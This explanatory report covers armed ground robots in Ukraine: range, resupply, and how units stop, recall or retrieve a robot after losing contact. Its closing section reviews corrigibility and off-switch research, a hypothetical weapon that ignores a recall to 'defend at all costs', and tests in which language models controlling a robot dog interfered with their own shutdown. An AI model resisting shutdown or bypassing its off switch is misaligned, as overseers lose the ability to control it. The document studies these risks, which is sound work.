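Detours also shrink the area a robot could reach. A robot that has to drive 1.5 km for every kilometre of progress gets only two-thirds as far, and because area depends on the square of the distance, the circle it could reach shrinks to 44% of its original area. The detour factors in this table are illustrative, not measured.

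| Km driven per km of progress | Reach, loaded | Area, loaded | Reach, empty | Area, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 37 km | 4,300 km² | 50 km | 7,850 km² |
| 1.3 | 28 km | 2,540 km² | 38 km | 4,650 km² |
| 1.5 | 25 km | 1,910 km² | 33 km | 3,490 km² |
| 2 | 18.5 km | 1,080 km² | 25 km | 1,960 km² |

A robot cannot get around some obstacles. A straight river 10 km from the starting point, with no bridge or ford, would cut off about a third of the circle a loaded robot could otherwise reach. Trenches, minefields and craters cut off smaller areas.

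A lost robot might not keep moving in one direction. If it turned at random after every kilometre, then after driving 37 km it would typically be about 6 km from its starting point, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A robot that followed a good road in the wrong direction would be more worrying, because it could get much farther away.

Not every model could do that. The basic Varkhan comes with an analogue radio link and two remote controls, and Air3F sells the navigation module only with the more expensive versions. The "Lava" regiment's self-driving supply robot is better equipped, but off its planned route it would have its cameras but no matching scan, and it is unclear how far it would get.

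### Ground, breakdown and enemy drones

Most robots near the front probably stop well before their batteries run out. An official quoted in *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (Washington Technology, 2026) said that operating a ground robot is much harder than flying a drone because there are so many more obstacles. Mint, an Indian newspaper drawing on Reuters, also gives limited mobility as one reason armies will still need infantry.

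One Ukrainian officer estimated that four in five robot runs fail. If those runs were 20 km long and the risk of failure was the same on every kilometre, about 5% of robots would get as far as 37 km. The 20 km is an assumption and the failure rate is one officer's estimate, but the result suggests that a robot's practical reach is much smaller than its range circle on a map.

Ground robots are slower than small aerial drones and easier to see. A Ukrainian commander told DW, the German broadcaster, that Russian forces "hunt" them, and his brigade sends its supply robots out at night. Bad weather also helps hide them. Deccan Herald reports that the robots that attacked the school in Kupiansk set out in the middle of the night in a snowstorm so that Russian drones would have trouble finding them.

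All this applies to a robot heading towards the enemy. If it turned round and drove to the rear, the enemy and the terrain would limit it less, because it would leave the belt that Russian drones watch most closely and the roads would generally be better. It would also be more likely to meet and harm civilians.

### The machine-gun robot that held a position for 45 days

The longest deployment that Ukrainian forces have described was of a Droid TW-12.7 operated by NC-13, a company of ground-robot operators in the Third Assault Brigade. The robot took the place of an infantry team, and its job was to fire on Russian soldiers who tried to advance.

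A corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that the robot defended a "key intersection" under constant attack. Drones overhead watched for movement and relayed what they saw. Once someone confirmed a threat, the operator about 10 km away fired the machine gun. The company's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said the robot did the work of three to six soldiers, according to the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva. It was most useful in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones could not see and Russian groups tried to slip through. He said the Russians never hit it or realized they were fighting a machine.

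In Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, Zinkevych said the robot left its post every two days and drove to a crew sheltering about 4 km behind the line of contact. The crew checked the weapon, loaded ammunition and recharged the battery, which took about four hours. They later bought spare battery packs, which cut that to two hours. Servicing therefore kept the robot out of action for about 8% of the time at first and about 4% later, not counting the 8 km round trip, which takes over an hour at the Droid's top speed.

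Ammunition was just as limited. The Droid holds 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025). A Browning M2 fires roughly 500 rounds a minute, so a full load lasts well under a minute of continuous fire. With a full reload every 48 hours, the robot could average no more than about 150 rounds a day. The corps spokesperson said such robots are limited by both batteries and ammunition, and that there is never enough of either. The unit's remedy is larger batteries, or two to four of them per robot.

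The accounts disagree about when the operation took place. Washington Technology puts it in the summer of 2025, and Business Insider puts it in December, when the corps released its video. But Zinkevych's company was only created in September, and Euromaidan Press reported the operation on 20 November, so the 45 days most likely fell between September and 20 November.

It is also unclear whether the robot held one position throughout. Zinkevych told Business Insider that it went to several positions, each time at the request of a local command post. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* describes the robot driving to a single crossroads each day and withdrawing to cover each evening. The corps stated, in Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days*, that the robot "went on combat duty" for 45 consecutive days, which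 fits either version. All these accounts come from the corps, its officers or the manufacturer, all of whom had reason to publicize a success.

### Why resupply holds a robot back

Most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them, Deccan Herald reports. The Droid lasted 45 days. The two figures must describe different circumstances, because if half of all robots were lost each day, a given robot's chance of lasting 45 days would be 1 in $2^{45}$, or about 1 in 35 trillion. A robot lasts roughly 24 hours when nobody looks after it or it has no good cover. The Droid lasted longer because it had a service crew within reach, drones overhead and apparently a well-chosen hiding place. It never had to operate for more than two days on a single charge or load of ammunition.

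Dependence on resupply arguably confines a robot more firmly than its software does, because an enemy can defeat a geofence with false satellite signals but can't use them to add charge to a battery. If the Droid had driven off in the wrong direction, it would have missed its next service and stopped, whether the cause was drift, a bad map or a hijacker. If a fleet shared one faulty boundary file, every robot in it might cross the line, but none would still be driving a week later unless someone had recharged it.

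Commanders could deliberately fit a robot with a smaller battery to strictly limit how far it could stray. A robot with a post 5 km forward does not need enough charge for 25 km. Commanders would be reluctant to do this, though, because a robot needs the spare charge to get home after a detour.

A robot's battery puts a firm but very loose limit on how far it can go. A commander may need the robot to stay in a strip 1 km wide when its battery only confines it to a circle 50 km across, and it could shoot the wrong people in its first ten minutes. The need for resupply does much more to prevent a robot from migrating than from straying outside its assigned area, and the argument has several weak points even for migration.

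### A parked robot needs very little power

Range figures describe a moving robot, and driving uses most of the energy. QinetiQ shipped the first MAARS, a remotely controlled American robot with a machine gun, in 2008. Its battery lasted 3 to 12 hours in use but up to a week in sleep mode, at least 14 times as long.

A robot that strayed 10 km, parked under some trees and entered sleep mode could therefore still have power days after its unit had given it up as lost. Whether it could still shoot depends on the design. A remotely fired gun like the Droid's can't fire unless an operator or an intruder still has a working link to it. A robot with autonomous targeting could fire at anyone who came past, if something woke it.

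When the battery is empty, the robot can no longer drive or aim, but its gun still holds live rounds that anyone who finds it can take. A robot carrying explosives is worse, because the charge stays explosive without power. How long it stays dangerous depends mostly on the fuse, and some mines have remained live after their timers should have made them safe. The 24 hours is therefore a fair guide to how long a robot stays mobile, but people may need to keep away from it for much longer.

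### Bigger tanks and robot supply lines

Fuel holds far more energy than a battery of the same weight, so a robot that runs on fuel can travel much farther. The Protector, Ukraine's largest ground robot when its video came out, has a range of up to 400 km, according to Haladei (2025), in *Video shows Ukrainian Protector ground drone*. It is a full-sized vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, and a person drives it remotely. In theory, it could reach any point in an area of about 500,000 square km, roughly the size of Spain. To get that far, it would have to cross many roads, rivers and checkpoints, and people would notice a driverless truck.

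The Vatag may be the more important machine, because it combines endurance with a weapon. It has a hybrid drive, carries over 2 tonnes and can navigate without GPS, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine unveils VATAG*. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the manufacturer showed it in Kyiv in September 2025 with a 25 mm cannon and advertised "autonomous behavioural decision-making". Exhibiting the robot does not show that it is ready for combat, and "autonomous" in a sales pitch could mean almost anything. Still, a company is now trying to sell a long-range robot that steers itself and carries a cannon.

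Robots can also bring supplies to other robots. Militarnyi's *Transports 250 kg of Cargo* describes a combat mission in which a small cargo robot, the Murakha-Mini, carried 150 kg and pulled a six-metre sled loaded with another drone and provisions. The route was 16 km one way, and the robot's stated range is 40 km, so it could get there and back on one charge. It could also carry batteries and belts of ammunition that far.

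A second robot could deliver a battery and ammunition, but a person would still have to swap the battery, feed the belt into the gun and clear any jam. In the 45-day operation, a crew did this work. Deccan Herald notes that when robots take a trench, soldiers must go there to hold it, or at least to change the batteries.

Aircraft can also extend a ground robot's reach by changing where it starts. Ryan reports that during the Third Army Corps' 2026 offensive around Lyman, heavy bomber drones carried ground robots to the flanks and rear of Russian positions. The front line may separate a robot that starts there from the nearest friendly mechanic, while enemy mechanics are close by. Its owners are therefore less likely to keep it running, and it is more likely to be captured and reused.

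### EATR, the robot that was meant to eat plants

One American project aimed to remove the need for resupply. Robotic Technology Inc., a small company, designed the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *EATR*, the company explained that it considered solar power too weak for most ground robots, so the machine would gather plants for fuel. Its sensors would tell wood and leaves from rocks and metal. An arm would pick up the plants, a shredder would cut them up, and an engine burning them would charge a battery.

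*EATR* (Finkelstein, 2010), a set of slides by the company's president, openly describes the robot's military appeal, saying it would be able to "occupy territory and perform missions with sensors or weapons indefinitely." A robot would need nearly the same abilities to migrate, although in the use described here its owners would have wanted it to be there.

Finkelstein estimated that 15 pounds (7 kg) of dry vegetation would let a robot drive 16 to 64 km, depending on the vehicle. The same amount would keep a stationary robot watching its surroundings for about 10 hours, or on standby for about 100. He called these estimates rough. Dry vegetation holds about 2 kWh of heat per pound, so at the 25% efficiency he assumed, 15 pounds yields 7.5 kWh of electricity, enough for 100 hours of standby at 75 watts. Fresh-cut plants hold less than a third as much energy as dry ones, and the robot uses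 some of that energy to find and shred them.

The company dismissed solar power. EATR's standby draw of 75 watts adds up to 1.8 kWh a day, and a square metre of solar panel produces perhaps 1 kWh on a sunny summer day, which is too little to keep the robot on standby, let alone drive it. But solar panels could plausibly keep a smaller robot's radio running for months while it was parked with most of its electronics switched off, without ever moving it far.

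EATR never came close to occupying territory. In 2009 the engine maker, Cyclone Power Technologies, connected a steam generator to a small plant-burning furnace and made enough steam to run an engine. Biodiesel Magazine reported this as the first stage of an $850,000 project. Press stories that the robot would eat corpses then drew far more attention than the engine, and both companies denied them. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* reported that the engineers still had to work out how the robot would recognise plants, chop them up and feed them into the furnace. A demonstration was due in April 2010, but Finkelstein's slides from that June still describe it as a future event, in which the engine would only charge the battery, not drive the vehicle. The project seems to have ended without a working robot.

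### What lasting migration would take

An armed robot would need power, ammunition and repairs to keep operating somewhere its owners never intended. It would also have to avoid being found, or be among people who wanted it there.

In 2026, some ground robots have ranges of hundreds of kilometres, others drive themselves along roads that another robot has scanned, and cargo robots carry supplies to the front every night. The Droid's 45 days suggest that a well-hidden gun robot can go unrecognised for weeks even when the enemy is close. But Ukrainian units do not describe a robot in any of these operations getting a new battery, ammunition belt or track without human help.

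A robot cannot yet travel far on its own, but it can with the help of a few people and a van. An unattended station that swaps batteries would make it much less dependent on that help. Such a station would be easier to build than a robot that fuels itself with wood, and armies have a reason to want one, since they would no longer need a crew 4 km behind the front line.

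## Can a robot be stopped or brought back after contact is lost?

A robot that has left its area will stop when its battery runs out, but its unit will usually want to stop it much sooner. The operator can order it to stop if the radio link still works. If the link has failed completely, the robot will do whatever it was programmed to do when it loses contact. If that doesn't stop it or bring it back, somebody has to go and find it.

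Contact can also fail in only one direction. An operator may lose the video while the robot still receives commands, so the robot will halt when ordered to, but the operator can't see that it has. If the commands fail while the video continues, the operator can see the robot moving but can't stop it.

The main source of engineering advice on this question is the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which covers uncrewed aircraft and boats as well as ground vehicles. Its precepts are recommendations to American programme managers. They describe what safety engineers think a robot should do, and a robot built in a hurry for the front in Ukraine may behave very differently.

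### Four kinds of stop

Cancelling an attack calls off one engagement, but the robot stays armed and may attack something else a minute later. Disabling the weapon prevents it from firing at anything, for example with a switch that cuts power to the firing circuit. Halting the vehicle stops it from moving, and recalling it means ordering it home.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon system into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Cancelling an attack interrupts targeting, disabling the weapon blocks the trigger, and halting the vehicle stops its mobility. Recalling a robot requires working navigation and mobility, so nobody can recall one that has halted with a broken track.

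An order that stops one of a robot's functions can leave others running. A halted robot may still shoot people who approach it, and a robot whose gun has been disabled can still carry the gun to the enemy. Halting a robot that carries explosives can leave a bomb in the wrong place. The Department of Defense therefore wants designers to identify which functions an abort command covers and to test that the command works.

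The abort command is supposed to put the robot in a "safe state", which the department defines in two ways. The glossary defines it as a state in which the robot cannot harm people. The main text defines it as a state that poses an acceptable risk in the circumstances, so a robot engaging a target with an armed weapon counts as safe to everyone except the enemy. Under the second definition, a designer could claim that a robot that loses contact and keeps guarding a road with a live gun is in a safe state.

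Even stopping a robot can be difficult. The department gives the example of a ground vehicle that loses communications and rolls down a slope into people or other vehicles. This can happen if the brakes need a command or power to engage. In another example, a boat's steering cable snapped and the boat entered its preset safe state, spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The department suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

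### A recall order, from the commander to the wheels

Suppose an armed robot has missed its turn and is heading for a village. A neighbouring unit sees and reports it, and a commander decides to bring it back.

The first delay comes from people, because the report has to reach the right commander, who then has to work out whose robot it is and find the operator. Meanwhile, a robot moving at 10 km/h covers 1 km every six minutes. Its own position report may be wrong, so the commander may have to rely solely on the neighbouring unit's report that the robot is outside its area.

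The operator then has to pick the right robot on the screen and give the order. The department recommends that each platform have a unique identifier, so that the order doesn't go to the wrong one. It also recommends that an abort switch require two separate actions in a fixed order, to prevent accidental use. An operator controlling several robots may send one abort to the whole group, then has to send a separate abort to any robot that doesn't respond. The operator can only tell which robot that is if each one acknowledges the order.

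The signal must then reach the robot. Hills, buildings and jamming can block it, and relays add delay. Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots*, an article about American work on remotely fired guns around 2013, reports that Robert Testa, who led the work at the army's Picatinny Arsenal, wanted the video to reach the operator within 250 milliseconds. In that time a robot moving at 10 km/h travels 70 cm, which hardly matters when recalling it. But a gun firing 10 rounds a second fires two or three rounds in that time, and more during the operator's reaction time and the delay in sending the command back. Small radio delays therefore matter a great deal when cancelling an attack.

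A fibre-optic or copper cable avoids jamming, but it can snag or break, leaving the robot with no link. The department suggests that the abort function may need its own command pathway, so that one failure doesn't disable both the ordinary controls and the abort. Two radios on neighbouring frequencies would add little protection, because one jammer could block both. A radio and a satellite link would be better, although an enemy who expects both can jam both.

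### How the robot knows that the order is genuine

When a robot receives a signal to stop or return, it has to authenticate the message, which means confirming that it comes from its claimed sender, usually with a secret cryptographic key. Without authentication, an enemy could order the robot to halt and then capture it. Harmon and Gage, two US Navy researchers, argued in *Current Technical Research Issues of Autonomous Robots Employed in Combat* (1984) that widely deployed combat robots "must be proven secure against enemy penetration and corruption". They added that existing computer security was not satisfactory, and that security takes up a good deal of a machine's computing resources.

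Militaries have sometimes left communication links unprotected. *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010), a student paper from the US Naval War College, recounts that insurgents in Iraq used a $26 program to watch video from American Predator drones. The insurgents could only watch, and the drones were aircraft, but a ground robot's links need protection too.

The Department of Defense wants a robot to check who sent an order and to reject even a genuine order if it is not valid in the robot's current mode. The robot should then report the rejection and fall back on a preset action, such as doing nothing. A network may also hold a message it could not deliver and pass it on later, so a robot that has been out of contact for an hour might receive an old order to advance after a new order to come home. To prevent this kind of error, the department wants messages put in the right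 sequence and a limit on how long each one stays valid.

Strict checks can also lock out the robot's owners. If a shell destroys the control station, a second operator needs the right keys to take over, and a robot that was out of contact while its unit changed keys would reject a genuine recall as a forgery. The robot could accept a halt order on weaker proof than an order to fire, since a false halt is less dangerous than a false shot. The department's advice is consistent with this approach in that it says firing should require two independent, validated messages in sequence. But weaker proof would also make a halt order easier for the enemy to forge, and a unit that had lost several robots this way would probably ask for stricter checks.

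### The way home

A robot that has accepted the recall still has to drive back. Its estimate of its own position may be wrong, shelling may have cut the road, and it may not have enough charge. The Droid TW-12.7, the machine-gun robot with a 25 km range, can't get home on the same charge once it has driven more than 12.5 km out. The unarmed Varkhan uses less energy after it drops its load, so it can go out a little further:

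$$\frac{d}{37} + \frac{d}{50} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx 21 \text{ km}$$

where 37 km and 50 km are its ranges loaded and empty. Beyond these distances a recall fails even if the radio works perfectly, and detours would shorten them.

For this reason, the department recommends choosing alternative recovery points along the route and making sure the robot has enough energy left to reach them. An operator should be able to change these points during the mission. Some can be places where the robot destroys itself or makes its weapon harmless if it has no chance of getting back.

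A returning robot has to signal its operator that it is on its way, and the operator has to warn the soldiers along its route. Otherwise, those soldiers will see an armed vehicle approaching and have no reason to think it is theirs.

### What the robot does when the link fails

Military planners expect links to fail. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the US directive on autonomous weapons lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure. The Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* recommended that a machine that unexpectedly loses its command link go into "a pre-determined and expected state". The 2021 version calls for a safe state, or one of acceptable risk, while the machine tries to re-establish the link.

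Hilliker, drawing on the defence writer Peter Singer, reports that operators lost control of three different earlier American robots because of electromagnetic interference. Some robots might just stop, but others "drive off the road, come back at you, spin around". These accounts are second-hand and the machines are now about twenty years old, but the Ukrainian defence adviser's description of current robots, quoted earlier, is much the same.

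Designers have four basic behaviours to choose from, and each replaces one danger with another.

| Lost-link behaviour | Danger it reduces | Danger it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The robot drives further out of its area | It stands in the open, perhaps still armed, where the enemy can capture it |
| Return | The enemy captures the robot, or it stays lost | An armed vehicle drives with nobody watching and may lead the enemy to its crew |
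| Continue | A brief loss of signal ruins the mission | An error goes uncorrected for as long as the robot keeps driving |
| Disarm | The gun shoots the wrong person, or an intruder uses it | The position is undefended, and the enemy can bring this about by jamming |

Whether the robot should halt or return depends on where it is and why it lost contact. Halting is sensible on an empty track, but on a road the robot could block the evacuation of the wounded. Returning works if a hill blocked the signal, since the robot may only have to back up a few hundred metres to regain it. It works badly if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation as well as the control link, because the robot then has to find its way home by dead reckoning.

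In one Department of Defense example, a ground vehicle that loses its command signal drives slowly to a preset exit point, using rear sensors to avoid obstacles. In another, a drone with no return points in its software flies out of range. The ground equivalent would be a robot that continues by default because nobody chose another response.

Combining preset responses avoids some of these problems. For example, a robot could halt for two minutes, then back up to where it last had a signal, and disarm if it still has no contact. The department recommends more than one preset response, and programming the robot to distinguish planned from unexpected losses of contact. A robot entering a tunnel on its planned route should not react as if it were under attack.

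A separate on-board system should carry out the chosen behaviour, not the software that lost track of the robot's position. The department suggests a "deterministic checkpoint", which can be a small, predictable program that checks whether the complicated software is staying within set limits of time and space. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than an AI system. In Firlej and Taeihagh's terms, the operator has lost direct control (the ability to override the machine) and has only indirect control, which is the trust that people can place in how the machine performs. A checkpoint gives people more reason for that trust, but it depends on the robot's sensors, so it can't detect every false position.

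### Targets approved before the link failed

A robot may lose contact just after its operator has approved a target. The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to choose new targets after losing communications. They could still attack targets that an authorised person had already selected.

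An approval can become outdated, because a truck that was carrying ammunition at noon may be carrying wounded people at three. The 2021 guide recommends giving each approval an expiry time suited to the mission, but doesn't specify how long. It also describes a drone that receives an order to fire just before the link fails. If the link comes back, the drone and its weapons should default to their planned or expected state, but the operator would be unwise to assume that they did.

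The current Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), sets a general rule for engagements. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A robot that has lost its link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement, but the rule does not obviously require it to stop driving.

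### How long should it wait?

Communication links often drop out, so a robot that disarmed at every interruption would be useless. The department would have the robot wait a preset time before disarming, but it does not recommend how long, and the choice is difficult.

Suppose a robot drives at 10 km/h, keeps driving when it loses contact, and disarms if it receives no valid signal for a set time. It can travel 1.7 km with a live weapon and nobody in control if the timer is set to 10 minutes, and 5 km if it is set to 30 minutes.

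The shorter timer looks better until one counts the false alarms. Suppose that outages last 5 minutes on average and are exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of an outage lasting longer than $T$ minutes is $e^{-T/5}$. Then

$$e^{-10/5} \approx 13.5\%, \qquad e^{-30/5} \approx 0.25\%$$

of outages trip the two timers. If a robot goes through ten such outages on a mission, the 10-minute timer disarms it at least once on 77% of missions, and the 30-minute timer on about 2.5%.

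Jamming makes the outages longer. The last column of the next table shows how long a timer would have to be set for only 1% of outages to trip it, and how far the robot could drive in that time.

| Average outage | Trip a 10-minute timer | Trip a 30-minute timer | Timer that only 1% trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13.5% | 0.25% | 23 minutes (3.8 km) |
| 15 minutes | 51% | 13.5% | 69 minutes (11.5 km) |
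| 60 minutes | 85% | 61% | 4.6 hours (46 km) |

The timer has to grow in proportion to the average outage, and the distance grows with it. In the bottom row, the timer is no longer a useful limit, because a Droid driving at top speed would exhaust its battery an hour before the timer ran out.

An army under jamming will tend to choose the longer timer. Its units notice every false alarm, because each one leaves a crossroads undefended. A robot straying for half an hour with a live gun is much rarer, and the people it endangers may be civilians who had no say in the setting. The enemy also has some control over the outages. If Russian troops learned that a robot disarmed after 10 minutes, they could jam it for 10 minutes and then attack. A 30-minute timer would force them to jam for three times as long, giving the defenders more time to locate the jammer.

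The exponential assumption probably overstates the benefit of the longer timer, because it treats outages behind a hill and outages caused by a jammer as the same kind of event. If 90% of outages average 5 minutes and 10% average an hour, 21% trip the 10-minute timer and 6% trip the 30-minute one. Tripling the wait then cuts false alarms by a factor of about three, compared with more than fifty in the simple model.

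### Ways around the timer problem

The trade-off is much less severe for the remotely fired robots that Ukraine mostly uses today, which can't shoot during an outage anyway. If the robot re-arms as soon as a genuine signal returns, a timer of a few seconds hinders the unit almost not at all, and it protects people from electrical faults and intruders. The timer hinders the unit much more if disarming is permanent, or if the robot can choose targets and fire by itself. Armies want robots that can fire by themselves partly because of jamming, so units will most want a long timer on the robots that most need a short one.

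Designers can also control driving and shooting separately. A robot that halts after one minute without a signal travels only about 170 m, even if its gun stays live for half an hour. That would suit a robot guarding a fixed post, as long as everyone who might approach it is an enemy. A robot on its way to the post doesn't need a live gun. The Department of Defense recommends loading and energising weapons as late as possible, and a gun that has no power until it reaches its post is much less dangerous if the robot takes a wrong turning. The crew still has to load the belt before departure, since nobody will be there to do it later.

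The signal that resets the timer needs authentication too. If it is always the same, an enemy could record it and play it back, and a robot that had lost contact with its owners would stay armed for as long as the enemy kept replaying it. The mechanism can also fail, as some self-destruct devices in mines have.

### Finding it and walking up to it

If the robot neither comes back nor answers, its unit has to decide whether to look for it. If the robot also halts when the timer runs out, a shorter timer leaves a smaller area to search around its last known position, about 9 square km for a 10-minute timer and about 79 square km for a 30-minute one. In practice the robot will usually be near a road. A radio beacon would help, but the enemy could also follow it, so the beacon should transmit only in reply to an authenticated call.

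A drone may find the robot quickly, but then somebody has to approach it. The department's rule is to consider an uncrewed machine unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe, explicitly including machines that have been out of sight or out of contact. Normally the operator would check the robot's status over the link. If the link is down, the retrieval team has to look at the machine itself, so it helps if the weapon has a safety indicator they can read from a distance, preferably from behind the gun.

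A robot that appears inactive may only be waiting for a signal. Its gun may still be loaded, possibly with a round that failed to fire. Restoring power restarts the software, and the department warns that this should not make the vehicle move or the weapon fire at the people servicing it. It recommends a way to block movement during recovery and to make the weapon visibly safe. It also mentions unexploded ordnance and chemical contamination as hazards at the scene.

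Measures against capture can make retrieval more dangerous. The 2007 guide recommends that programmes consider features that keep the enemy from capturing and reusing a robot. An explosive charge that goes off when someone opens the casing would do that, but it would also kill a mechanic from the robot's own side who opened it without the code, so erasing the software is safer.

The enemy may also reach the robot before the retrieval team does. Hilliker recounts that insurgents captured an American bomb-disposal robot and rewired it as a mobile bomb. A team that finds its robot after two days has to consider that somebody may have tampered with it.

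The department recommends losing the robot rather than endangering someone. Near the front, that will often mean destroying it with a drone. If the robot is in or too close to a village, the unit may still have to send people to retrieve it, or a second robot with a tow rope.

### Deciding in advance

Many of these choices should not be made in a hurry, and once contact is lost the robot can't receive a commander's decision. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write their choices down beforehand in an "advance control directive". This is modelled on the medical advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first learn how the system behaves through simulation, exercises and trials, and then authorise what it may do when nobody can supervise it.

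Devitt developed the idea mainly for systems that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. One example is a fleet of unarmed underwater vehicles that strays into another country's waters. She suggests speeding up long missions in simulation so that a commander can see in an afternoon what the machine might do over weeks. The same method could show what happens if a ground robot loses its link at any given point on its route.

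A directive for an armed ground robot could specify the robot's lost-link behaviour for each stretch of road, the length of its timers, and its recovery points. It could also state who will retrieve the robot if it is damaged, how they will make it safe, and when they should destroy it instead. Much of this is already in the Department of Defense's advice on mission planning. Devitt would also make a named person responsible for these decisions. If an officer sees in simulation that a robot sometimes reaches the village, and still signs an order for it to continue without contact, the officer can't easily claim later that nobody could have foreseen that outcome.

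Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers this as a method and does not set out the legal or operational limits that a particular directive would need. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for it to work. Preset orders may become outdated much sooner than a patient's stated wishes, because a front line can move in an afternoon. The department wants the latest orders to override preset ones, which is sensible as long as new orders can reach the robot. If the enemy takes the recovery point after the link has failed, the robot will still drive there, as its preset orders require.

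## Could the robot's own software resist being stopped?

A stop order can arrive intact, carry the right key and still have no effect, even if the robot has no broken parts and no intruder in its computer. This would happen if the robot's software treated the order as an obstacle to its mission. Researchers have discussed the possibility for years, mostly with far more capable machines than today's armed robots in mind. The argument has three premises:

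1. The system pursues a goal, in the sense that it picks whichever action it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Being stopped would prevent it from reaching the goal.
3. The system is capable enough to work this out and to find a way of avoiding it.

If all three are true, the system has a reason to avoid being stopped, even without a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent out for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, a robot ordered to hold a crossroads can't hold it while switched off.

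The second premise is true of almost any unfinished task, but the other two are doubtful for the robots now at the front. Even a system with a reason to avoid being stopped may have a stronger reason to obey. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, which could include respecting its operators' wishes. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Likewise, a robot could prefer to finish its mission until somebody orders it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

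### How much should a recall be worth?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned the argument into a design problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system must let its creators alter it or switch it off, and must not deceive them. It should also repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the fault. Any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

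They study a system that maximises a score. The programmers choose one score for normal work and another for shutting down when somebody presses a button. Route-planning software for a robot is a simple example. Suppose that it gets 10 points for a finished mission, and that it has three routes to choose from:

- A hill route stays in radio contact, and there is a 10% chance that the commander recalls the robot.
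- A valley route is out of contact, so no recall can arrive, but it is slower, which takes half a point off a finished mission.
- A route along the edge of the intended area also costs half a point, and it alarms the commander so much that the chance of a recall rises to 50%.

The planner's choice depends on how many points it gets for a mission that ends in a recall.

| Points for a recalled mission | Hill | Valley | Edge | Route chosen |
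|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 4.75 | Valley, where no recall can arrive |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.75 | Hill |
| 20 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 14.75 | Edge, which provokes a recall |

The points are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove the general pattern. A system that scores too little for shutting down gains by preventing the shutdown, and one that scores too much gains by causing it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose.

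Making the two scores equal removes both incentives in this example, but it gives the planner no reason to stay reachable, so the planner would still take the valley if that were the faster route. Penalties for blocking the button don't solve the problem either, because the system can still gain by getting around them in ways the programmers didn't think of. The researchers found no scoring rule that met all their requirements.

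### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is unsure of what people want. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose that the robot gives its plan a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 30% chance of costing the human 20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

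$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1$$

If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

The robot does best by leaving its switch alone, because the human's decision tells it something it didn't know.

A robot that is certain its plan is worth 10 points learns nothing by waiting for a human to decide whether to stop it. If it also expects the human to stop it by mistake one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9 points on average, so it does better to bypass the off switch. Letting a robot do this can even be the right design. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

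The result assumes that the robot aims to serve its operator, which is a large part of what a designer is trying to achieve. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and calls some of the original assumptions typically unrealistic. In war, if the enemy can forge stop orders, each order is weaker evidence of what the commander wants, and a robot that reasons this way has less reason to obey a genuine one.

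### "Defend at all costs"

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a response to the draft text of the CCW talks, applies the argument to weapons. It describes a hypothetical unit whose objective is to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, its commanders try to recall it, but the system treats the recall as contradicting its objective and continues to operate.

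This is a scenario, and Colijn and Podar do not report any weapon having behaved this way. Yet they write in their summary, without qualification, that AI "resists shutdown". *Corrigibility*, the source they cite for the problem, says it is straightforward to make simple, less powerful agents shut down at the press of a button. The problem begins only when a system is intelligent and independent enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

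The scenario is more believable as an ordinary programming mistake. If a programmer ranks the mission above a recall, the robot will ignore the recall even if it has no intelligence, just as it would cross its boundary if target tracking outranked the geofence. Testers can find this mistake by sending a recall during an exercise.

### What tests on language models have found

The evidence of software interfering with its own shutdown comes from large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, reports a test in which a model controlled an unarmed robot dog and had to patrol a room containing a shutdown button. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model interfered with the shutdown after seeing a person press the button. Explicit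 instructions to allow shutdown made interference less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

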